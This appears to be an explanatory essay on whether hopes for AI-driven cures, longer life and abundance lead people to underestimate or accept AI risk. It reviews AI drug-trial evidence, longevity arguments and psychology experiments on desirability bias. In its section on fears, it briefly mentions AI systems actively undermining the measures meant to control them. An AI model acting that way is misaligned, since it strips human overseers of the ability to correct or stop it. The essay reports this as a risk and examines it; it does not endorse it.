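# Hopes for AI cures, long life and abundance as motives for discounting AI risk

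## What does it mean to discount a danger because of hope?

Many people hope that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cure diseases, slow aging, end scarcity or get them out of a bad situation. Many researchers warn that the same technology could cause great harm, even human extinction. Hope may lead people to discount this danger, which can mean either thinking it less likely than the evidence warrants or seeing it clearly and accepting it because they judge the benefit worth the risk.

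Take a 70-year-old man with heart disease that his cardiologist can slow but not reverse. He has read that AI may soon design treatments that reverse it, and he wants companies to build AI as fast as they can. When his daughter asks about the warnings that AI is dangerous, he says the danger is small.

A seriously ill man who discounts the danger of AI may mean that a catastrophe is unlikely. If the evidence points to a higher probability and his wish for treatment keeps his own figure down, he has a lowered estimate. Or he may mean that the danger is small compared with what he stands to gain. He will probably die within some years anyway, so he will take a risk that a healthy 30-year-old would refuse. This is an accepted risk, because his illness has not changed the probability he gives.

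### The removed-benefit test

One question helps to tell these apart: would the probability he states change if the benefit disappeared?

Suppose a man who hopes AI will cure his heart disease says there is a one in a hundred chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. A week later, ordinary medicine produces a cheap pill that cures him. The pill doesn't change how dangerous AI is. If he now says the chance is one in ten, his hope for a cure had been lowering his estimate. If he still says one in a hundred but no longer sees a reason to hurry AI development, his hope had affected only how much risk he would accept.

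Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *B* the gain if things go well and *L* the loss if they do not. Someone who goes by expected value will favor going ahead when (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, or equivalently when *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the gain, the limit is 10%. A larger gain raises the limit, so this person would accept a higher risk. But it gives no reason to change *p*, so anyone who lowers their estimate of *p* because of the gain is making a mistake.

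The pill removes the man's stake in AI without changing what AI can do. If he were asked instead to imagine that AI will never cure anything, he could reasonably revise his number, because an AI too weak to cure heart disease may also be too weak to cause a catastrophe. An unchanged number is weaker evidence than a changed one, because he may repeat his first answer to look consistent, or he may have picked up other reasons for his belief during the years he spent hoping. The test can show whether the wish affects his number, but not which number is right.

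One person can also have both attitudes, underestimating the risk and being willing to take a larger one. The attitudes still call for different replies, because new evidence about AI may correct an underestimate but may not sway someone who already acknowledges the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, acknowledges it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

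Readers easily confuse the risk a person would accept with the risk that person expects. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls publishing his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. He put it as high as 0.02. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of how likely AI was to cause such a catastrophe, and one asked why it was so low. He had not made such an estimate, but he then gave one, also about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction. Although the figures match, someone could change either without changing the other.

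### The hopes and the fears

Americans' most common hope for AI is that it will cure diseases. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, reported a survey of 51,993 Americans who chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Among them, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, 36% chose helping people with disabilities, and 23% chose making life easier in general. That last hope is a milder version of abundance, the idea that AI could make goods and services so cheap that scarcity largely ends.

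These figures measure what people want from AI, not what they expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) sets out the standard philosophical account, in which hope combines a desire for an outcome with a belief that it is possible. An optimist also believes the outcome is likely. A patient can hope for a miraculous cure while thinking it very improbable, so a hopeful person need not have misjudged anything.

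The larger hopes usually depend on systems well beyond today's medical software. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people at nearly all mental work, though definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while *Keep the Future Human* (2023) applies the term "full" AGI only to systems that work on their own at or beyond expert level across roughly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people, able to do intellectual work that no person or group could.

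Hopes for a much longer life often depend on longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than a year to remaining life expectancy each year. Aubrey de Grey gave an early account of the idea, which he called "actuarial escape velocity", in *Escape Velocity* (2004). He noted that at the ages when most people die, a person's chance of dying in a given year rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine cut death rates at every age by 10% a year, it would cancel this rise. If death rates fell faster, people's remaining life expectancy would increase as time passed.

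De Grey argued that aging would not need a complete cure at the start, because a first round of therapies that added 30% to healthy life would give patients about 20 more years, during which researchers could develop the next round. He thought people who got the first therapies only just in time would probably outlive their parents by no more than 20 to 30 years, while people slightly younger might never become frail.

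This is why people's general hopes for medicine can turn into hopes of being saved themselves. A ten-year delay that means little to medicine as a whole may take up all the time the 70-year-old has left. *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine* describes technologists who try to match their lifetimes to the pace of scientific progress, partly by staying alive long enough to reach its next stage.

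One of the two main fears about AI is misuse, in which people use it to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Fraud with AI is well documented, and criminal groups already use AI in cyberattacks. The evidence on weapons is less direct. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

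The other fear is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that AI systems may actively undermine the measures meant to control them, or people may passively hand control over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for such scenarios but were improving in relevant areas. Evidence about future dangers comes largely from modeling, laboratory studies and theory. Assessing them therefore depends more on personal judgment than assessing documented harms does, which may leave more room for wishful thinking.

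Either route could in principle end in an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Estimates of the chance vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The audience at a public event at Harvard University, answering a similar question, gave a median of around 50%. Part of the gap is probably because the audience had chosen to attend an event about the subject. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) records individual estimates from effectively zero to 99.9%, and notes that people mean different outcomes by "doom".

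Estimates of the danger vary so widely that nobody can tell whether hope has lowered a person's estimate just by comparing it with the correct one. A low estimate may come from hope or from a different reading of weak evidence. It is more useful to check whether the estimate changes when the person's hopes change.

### Why a link between hope and low concern is not enough

People who want advanced AI soon tend to think it is easier to control than others do. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build AGI and how far they agreed with statements about its risks. One statement was that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement was 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who thought humanity should never build it.

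The belief that the danger is small may have come before the hope, in which case it isn't wishful thinking. An expert who thinks that an off switch will work has less reason to want a delay and can look forward to the benefits with less worry. Similarly, the man with heart disease may have looked into the warnings years ago, found them weak, and only then allowed himself to hope.

Another possible reason some experts rate the danger low is that they have not encountered the arguments for it. Among Field's respondents, 41% of those who did not know the term "scalable oversight" agreed with the statement about turning AIs off, compared with 15% of those who did. The term refers to methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. The survey's findings are limited because only about a tenth of those invited replied, and people interested in AI safety may have been more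 willing to answer.

Selection can also produce a link between hope and low concern without changing anyone's mind. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are already optimistic about AI progress are more likely to take up AI as a career. In the predictions it examined, the median researcher working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI Impacts grants that greater expertise or wishful thinking could also explain the gap. Its argument is about when AI will arrive, but the same reasoning applies to danger. Someone who thinks that AGI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to take a job building it, so the people who do take those jobs will tend to have low estimates of the danger from the start.

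A general liking for technology could produce the same pattern. Anthropic found that the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day, both at work and in their personal lives, were less worried than the public about every harm on its list. Nearly two-thirds of them called themselves early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public, and Anthropic thinks this outlook probably explains the difference in worry. If so, the outlook produces both their hopes and their low level of worry, and losing the hopes would not make them more worried.

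People can be enthusiastic about AI and still worry about its risks. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 83% of the Americans who expected AI's impact to be very negative thought that government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. Many of these optimists seem to take the hazards seriously, although a question about regulation does not measure how likely they think a catastrophe is.

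Following the same people over time can help show whether the preference or the expectation came first. *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* measured the preferences and expectations of uncommitted young voters four times in the month before the vote. This design lets researchers test whether a preference in one week predicts an expectation in the next, and whether an expectation predicts a later preference (UT Austin, 2010). Preferences predicted later expectations, but expectations did not predict later preferences. This points to desirability bias, the causal effect of wanting an outcome on how likely one thinks it is. Some other influence that changed during the same weeks could still explain such a result.

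The election case also differs considerably from the AI case. The voters predicted the result they hoped for, whereas the man with heart disease hopes for a cure and estimates the chance of a separate event, a catastrophe. His hope could still affect that estimate, because a catastrophe would deprive him of the cure, which gives him a reason to want a catastrophe to be unlikely. Whether it does so in practice is an empirical question, and each kind of evidence can answer only part of it.

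| Kind of evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Whether changing what people want changes the probability they state | Whether an effect found with small stakes also holds for AI and for one's own survival |
| Surveys | Whether hopeful people give lower estimates, or are willing to run higher risks | Which came first, unless the survey returns to the same people |
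| Forecasting records | Whether past predictions missed in the direction the forecaster wanted | Whether the wish caused the miss; how well people judge a catastrophe that has not happened |
| Personal accounts | How someone weighs hope against danger, including open acceptance of a risk | Whether the stated reasons are the real ones, and how common they are |
| History | How promised benefits affected attention to hazards whose outcome is now known | Whether AI resembles the earlier technology; writers tend to pick cases that went badly |
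| Formal models | How much risk a given benefit would justify under stated assumptions | What people actually believe, and whether their probabilities are right |

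## How likely is AI to bring cures, longer lives and abundance?

How much risk a patient could sensibly accept for a cure depends on how likely the cure is and whether it would come in time. Leaders of AI companies have made large promises about both. Most came with conditions that other people tend to leave out when they repeat the promises.

### What the company leaders promised

The most detailed promise is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, starting only once someone has built what he calls powerful AI. He defines this as systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such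 AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. A data center full of these systems would probably count as a superintelligence, since no group of people could match its output.

Amodei expects AI to make it possible to reliably prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious diseases. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more, and that people could live to about 150. He admits that he used no rigorous method to make this list, and some of his caveats matter a great deal to people who are already ill. For example, AI might prevent Alzheimer's disease, but the damage in existing patients may be very difficult to reverse. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, uses the same definition of powerful AI to mark the level at which he becomes concerned about risks to civilization.

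Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and runs the drug design company Isomorphic Labs, made a vaguer promise on the American television program *60 Minutes* in 2025. He said "one day maybe we can cure all diseases" and, on timing, "Maybe within the next decade or so" (Fanatical Futurist, 2025). CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* summarizes his view as being that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. Isomorphic's stated mission, to "solve all disease", has no date.

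The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest date for longevity escape velocity, telling *The Guardian* in 2024 that he expected it in the early 2030s. Amodei says only that escape velocity might follow once lifespans reach 150, with no guarantee that it is biologically possible.

These men lead or advise companies that need investors, and Amodei worries that AI companies sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. Reid (2026), in *Only a Constellation of Stars*, places Hassabis's promise in a 55-year series of similar promises from respected institutions. None delivered a cure for everything, though most led to modest progress. That record is a good reason to doubt that AI will cure everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will help, because none of the earlier programs had a comparable tool.

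### From a drug idea to a treated patient

A new drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, then test the best candidates in cells and animals. If the results look safe enough, the developer tests the drug in people in three phases. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the evidence. After approval, someone still has to manufacture the drug, pay for it and get it to patients.

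The figures below for human trials come from the FDA, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The figure for early work comes from *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of AI in drug discovery.

| Step | Usual time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|
| From target to a candidate drug ready for final animal tests | 3 to 5 years | Not given |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% |
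| Phase 2: signs that it works, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3: comparison with a placebo or existing treatment, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | About 25% to 30% |

AI has clearly shortened the first step, finding a drug candidate. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company that uses AI to propose both targets and molecules, took about 18 months to find one for rentosertib, a pill for a lung disease. In Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), the company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, says its record times for reaching a candidate are 9 to 18 months, but that in the steps after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

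Hassabis told *60 Minutes* that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. Ten years is about how long it usually takes to develop a drug, including trials, and better design software mainly shortens the work before trials. Fiona Marshall, president of biomedical research at Novartis, suggests in *Fortune* (2026) that AI could eventually cut five years from the average discovery time, but that developers can't use an algorithm to skip human safety trials.

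Multiplying the three pass rates gives 6% to 7%, so about 1 in 16 drugs that enter human trials gets through all of them. AI could raise this rate by choosing better targets and molecules. If it doubled the share of drugs that pass Phase 2, about twice as many would reach patients, even if each one still took years to get there.

### The drugs now in trials

Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Patients survive an average of 3 to 4 years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the first trial of rentosertib in patients. Existing drugs slow the disease but cannot stop it. Insilico used AI both to identify rentosertib's target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate the molecule that blocks it, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets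 fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported the Phase 2a trial of rentosertib, an early test of whether the drug works. In the trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. *TechBio 3.0* gives about 80 mL as the smallest change that matters to patients. Side effects included liver toxicity, diarrhea and low potassium, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The result is encouraging, but a trial with only about 18 people in each group and three months of treatment could not show whether rentosertib helps anyone live longer.

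Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the first patient in the Phase 3 trial a dose in September 2026. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, and one of the lead investigators expects approval 3 to 4 years after the start if all goes well. Patients diagnosed on the day the trial began would, on average, die at about the time the drug could reach the market. AI cut the first stage of development to 18 months, and Insilico announced its candidate in early 2021, but the whole process will still have taken about ten years.

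Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) discusses a Phase 3 trial in which 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on a rival pill. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). But calling zasocitinib an AI-designed drug would overstate AI's role. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, used both physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

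A third candidate, GB-0895, is an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines improved with AI. It's in two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with main results due in late 2028 or early 2029. Other candidates have failed, including one in Phase 2a and one that its developer dropped in Phase 1. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

Isomorphic Labs, the company behind the promise to solve all disease, has moved more slowly than Hassabis predicted. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reports that the expected start of its first clinical trials slipped from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. Hassabis later said he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical work (Quartz, 2026). In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and positive preclinical results, but was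 still working towards its first trials.

### Why medicine may stay slow

AI can help scientists produce ideas faster than they can test them. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. A longer list of good ideas is still useful, and these findings rest on scientists' own impressions, but the findings match what has happened with drugs.

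Researchers at the AI companies expect the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. For example, an AI system called Robin identified a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. According to Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Robin did in hours the reading and analysis that usually take a research team weeks or months. The treatment still has to go through trials.

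AI also has less to learn from in biology than in language. Developers trained language models on enormous amounts of text, and a user can judge an answer in seconds. No comparable set of detailed measurements exists for human bodies over decades, and a drug's side effects may take years to appear. Amodei accepts much of this. He notes that cells and animals grow at their own speed, and that scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. He therefore doubts that even powerful AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year.

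### What more capable AI could change

Amodei expects AI to do nearly everything that biologists do, including designing experiments and directing them in real laboratories, whereas he says the pessimists picture it as a tool for analyzing data. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. One example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists first noticed the unusual bacterial DNA behind it in the 1980s but took about 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. If they could have seen this sooner by thinking better, many more such discoveries may be waiting, and Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast.

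He also thinks trials would speed up if drugs worked better, since much of their slowness comes from measuring small benefits. Larger benefits do allow smaller trials, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. But a smaller trial is not necessarily shorter. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators authorized within about nine months. Those trials could finish quickly because the virus was spreading fast and people in the placebo group soon became ill. Testing whether a treatment prevents dementia 15 years from now would take much longer, unless researchers find an early biological sign that reliably predicts the disease.

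AI could help find such signs, or simulate biology well enough that fewer drugs fail in people. AI has often exceeded expectations, so it would be rash to rule this out. Determining the structure of a single protein could once take years, but DeepMind's AI predicted 200 million structures in one year. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most forecasters had expected too little. However, AI has often advanced fastest where it could check its work quickly, as in mathematics and programming. DeepMind could also train its system on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had already worked out by experiment, whereas researchers have no similar collection of data on people in whom medicine has slowed aging.

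### The prospects for a much longer life

The best-known case against radical life extension comes from mortality records. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Overall, life expectancy was still rising, but more slowly than before. The paper finds it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will survive to 100. It concludes that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow biological aging.

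A rough calculation shows why the exception matters. If the risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age, as de Grey noted, it doubles about every seven years. Treatments that halved the risk at every age would give a 77-year-old the same risk of dying as a 70-year-old has today, and would add only about seven years to life. To raise the typical lifespan from 75 to 150 this way, medicine would have to cut death rates more than a thousandfold.

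Slowing aging would extend life far more, at least for the young. If the risk of death rose by 5% a year instead of 10%, people treated from birth would live nearly twice as long. A man who started treatment at 70 would gain only about five years, because his risk would already be high. To gain much more, he would need treatments that repair existing damage, or a series of new treatments that each arrive before he dies.

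Amodei points out that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. These facts suggest that no general law of biology prevents longer lives, but they are little help in predicting how soon people could live longer. He also argues that a lifespan of 150 is "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century. This is one of his weaker arguments, because much of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, as he acknowledges, and can't be repeated.

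If AI made medical research ten times as fast, that would be enough, on paper, for medicine to reach escape velocity. By Amodei's figures, death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. On de Grey's reasoning, death rates from all causes would have to fall by more than 10% a year, about five times as fast. But this comparison assumes that every cause of death would respond as cancer has, and that the speed-up would apply to the treatments people receive, not just to discoveries.

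### What abundance would require

Hassabis predicts "radical abundance", but in an interview described in *Fortune* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he expects a turbulent decade of transition first. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that intelligence and energy would become extremely plentiful in the 2030s. Neither prediction includes a figure for growth or income that anyone could later check.

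Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing countries' economies grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. His figures support only the ten-year estimate. At 20% a year, income per person would rise from about $2,000 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, compared with about $13,000 in China now. Population growth in Africa would make income per person lower than this. Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, because corruption, weak institutions and people's reluctance to change can hold an economy back.

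The American economy of 2026 is growing strongly but is nowhere close to abundance. Axios (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed part of an upward revision to business investment in AI. Much of that investment goes into building data centers, which adds to growth whether or not AI later makes other goods cheap. Productivity is a better guide to abundance, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that output per hour had risen by 2.1% in a year, towards the low end of its recent range. At that rate, output per hour would take about 33 years to double, whereas output would double in less than four years in Amodei's dream scenario.

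Abundance also depends on who receives the income. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. If the share for all of 2026 is also below half, it will be the first such year since records began in 1929. AI may not have caused the fall. But if AI raises output while labor's share keeps shrinking, people who live on wages could miss much of the benefit unless prices fall sharply or governments redistribute the gains.

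### Which hopes are well founded

The hope for better drugs is well founded. The first drugs that AI helped to discover could reach patients between 2027 and the early 2030s, and zasocitinib may do so within months. They treat particular diseases, and most of the candidates at earlier stages will probably fail. Companies developed these drugs with the AI they already had, so this hope doesn't depend on superintelligence.

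Cures for most major diseases within a decade or two are possible but much less certain. They would probably require AI close to what Amodei describes, followed by years of trials. A 70-year-old with heart disease can reasonably hope for better treatment in his eighties, but a complete cure is less likely. Current evidence doesn't support any date for the end of all disease.

Longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s is very unlikely. Medicine would have to slow or repair aging in people who are already old, show that the treatments work and supply them widely, all within a few years. Escape velocity becomes more plausible later in the century if superintelligence greatly speeds up research, although biology may still set unknown limits.

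Software, advice and other digital services could realistically become cheaper in the next few years. Ending scarcity would be harder, because basics such as food, housing and care need land, energy and physical work as well as intelligence. Making these basics very cheap would probably take superintelligence, huge numbers of robots and new sources of energy, and whether poor people could then afford them would depend on political decisions.

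## Does wanting an outcome make people expect it?

Hope for a cure can lower someone's estimate of AI's danger only if wanting an outcome can change how likely people think it is. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s, mostly with cards, sports and elections. They have found that desire often changes what people predict will happen but has less effect on the probabilities they give. Fear may affect those probabilities more than hope does.

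### The marked-card experiment

*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a 2007 review by Krizan and Windschitl, describes a classic experiment that Marks ran with children in 1951. She used five pairs of card packs. Both packs in a pair had the same share of picture cards, either 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, but drawing a picture won the child a point with one pack and lost a point with the other. Marks told the children the proportions and asked before each draw whether they expected a picture. When only 10% of the cards had pictures, almost half the children expected one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point.

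Irwin repeated the test with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Across all the packs, 61% expected the marked card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

In these early versions the experimenter knew which cards the participant wanted and asked for the prediction aloud, so a tone of voice could have hinted at an answer. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, removed this problem with a procedure that anyone could repeat. They prepared 30 decks of ten cards. Each card in a deck carried one of two marks, such as Z or Y, and between three and seven of the cards carried the mark they were testing. In each round:

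1. A computer privately tells the participant what the tested mark is worth. Drawing it will win $1, lose $1 or change nothing. The other mark is always worth nothing.
2. The experimenter, who doesn't know these values, says how many cards carry each mark.
3. The participant predicts on the computer which mark will come up, and earns 25 cents for a correct prediction.
4. The experimenter shuffles the deck and draws a card, but nobody learns the results until all 30 rounds are over.

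The participant can't influence the draw, so the best strategy is to predict the more common mark and ignore the money at stake. But the 15 students predicted the tested mark 69% of the time when drawing it would win them $1, 50% when it was worth nothing and 38% when it would lose them $1. The effect was largest when the deck held five cards of each kind.

Krizan and Windschitl pooled the experiments of this type available by 2007. They included only studies in which researchers varied what people wanted and people could not control the outcome. They also separated outcome predictions, where people say what will happen, from likelihood judgments, where people say how probable an outcome is.

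In games of chance, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds that people would predict it by 2.26 across 12 samples. An effect of this size would raise the share of people predicting a marked card from 40% to 60%. Krizan and Windschitl left Marks's result out of this figure because it was far larger than the rest and came from children.

In games of chance, wanting an outcome hardly changed how likely people judged it to be. The average effect across nine samples was 0.01 standard deviations, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. In five samples that used more natural events, such as contests between people, the average effect was 0.20.

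The effect of desire on expectations varies widely. In two experiments, researchers split people into arbitrary teams for a dart-throwing contest, and people rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the opposing team rated them. In a quiz contest, desire had no significant effect overall. People were too optimistic about a teammate's chances on easy topics and too pessimistic on hard ones, although they wanted the teammate to win on both.

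### Guessing in a hopeful direction

Someone can predict that a card will be marked while knowing that the chance is only 50%. Windschitl and colleagues think this explains most of the gap between predictions and likelihood judgments. When people can't tell from the evidence which outcome to predict, they have to guess, and they tend to guess the one they want. A question about probability leaves less room for guessing, because anyone who knows that five cards in ten are marked can answer 50%.

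Another possible explanation was that desire makes four cards in ten seem like more than they are, or that people need less evidence before predicting something they want. To test these ideas, Windschitl and colleagues replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes a louder noise. Participants won or lost $1 depending on which answer was true, regardless of which they chose. If desire distorted how people weigh evidence, it should have had at least as much effect here, since vague memories are easier to distort than a card count. But participants chose a given answer 58% of the time if its being true would win them $1 and 52% if it would cost them $1, a difference that could easily be chance.

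Another experiment added questions that students would know nothing useful about, such as which of two obscure men invented the lava lamp. Students chose the tested answer to these questions 48% of the time when it would win them money and 31% when it would lose them money. This fits the guessing explanation, although the experiment was too small to show a reliably larger effect than on the ordinary questions.

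In the most direct test, participants rated each card draw twice, once as a statistical assessment and once as a hunch. Wanting a card affected their hunches but not their assessments.

Later work suggests that the wording of the question matters even when the possible answers are the same. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues showed 269 students a video of a close college basketball game. Each student was assigned a team by coin flip and would get a candy bar if that team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left and the teams one point apart. 75% of students named their own team when asked which team would win, compared with 49% when asked which team was more likely to win.

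Asking people to predict which team will win is logically almost the same as asking which team is more likely to win, since they should predict the team they think more likely. But Park and colleagues argue that people take a request for a prediction as leaving more room for a hunch. If so, a hopeful person who says that AI will turn out fine might still estimate the same probability of harm as someone without those hopes.

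### Football fans and voters

A candy bar or a dollar may be too small a prize to create the kind of desire that matters in life. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, therefore studied fans of American professional football, who already cared a great deal about the results. They asked the fans to predict each week's games throughout the 17-week 2008 season. They paid them up to $3.50 a week for accuracy and gave the best forecaster each week a $50 gift card. The analysis covers the 386 fans who answered in at least 14 weeks.

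On average, the fans' favorite teams won exactly half their games, but every week fans predicted a win for their favorite at least 60% of the time. Good teams may have more fans, and fans know more about their own team. After the researchers adjusted for both, fans were still 16 percentage points more likely to predict that a team would win if it was their favorite.

By the end of the season, after four months of results, fans had become better at telling which games their team would win, but they were still as optimistic as they had been after four weeks. A fan can learn to tell his team's easy games from its hard ones and still overrate its chances in both.

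The bias was largest when the outcome was most uncertain. When the bookmakers' figures gave a team a 50% chance of winning, its fans predicted a win about 70% of the time.

The study's main weakness is that it could not randomly assign people to favor a team. Massey and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking half the fans each week how much they wanted their team to win. Fans were more likely to predict a win in weeks when they wanted it more. Loyalty could also explain the results, because a fan may refuse to predict a defeat that he privately expects. The study also asked for predictions, and the card experiments had found the most bias on that kind of question.

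The study of young voters in 2008 found that preferences predicted later expectations, but it could not show how. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) examined how desire affects people's response to evidence. They recruited 900 Americans before the 2016 presidential election and analyzed the answers of 811. Each person said whom they wanted to win, then moved a slider to show whom they expected to win and how confident they were. Participants then read about polls favoring either Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, assigned at random, and moved the slider again.

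People usually want what they already expect, so it is hard to tell whether they accept news because they like it or because it fits their beliefs. In 2016, though, many people who wanted Trump to win expected Clinton to win, so a poll favoring Trump was welcome to them but contradicted their belief. The researchers recruited about equal numbers of people whose wishes conflicted with their expectations and people whose wishes matched them.

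Tappin and colleagues found that people shifted their expectations further towards the polls when the polls favored the candidate they wanted, whether or not they had expected that candidate to win. The effect was modest. Among the 370 people who were not already very confident, the median shift was 3.1 points on a 100-point scale after welcome news and 0.7 points after unwelcome news. Supporters of both candidates showed a similar bias once the researchers accounted for people who had started out almost certain.

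A difference of two or three points from one news story would not matter much, but if it recurred with each new story, two people who followed the same news for years could end up with very different expectations. Someone hoping for a cure might accept a report that AI companies have made their systems safer more readily than a report that they have not.

### Do people learn more from good news?

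Some psychologists think wanting an outcome makes people expect it whenever they learn about their own future. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) asked 32 people to estimate both their own and the average person's chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as a burglary. After each pair of estimates, the researchers showed them the real average. Later the participants made all the estimates again.

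Participants revised their estimates of their own risk more when the real figure was better than they had thought than when it was worse. They remembered good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting the bad news does not explain the difference.

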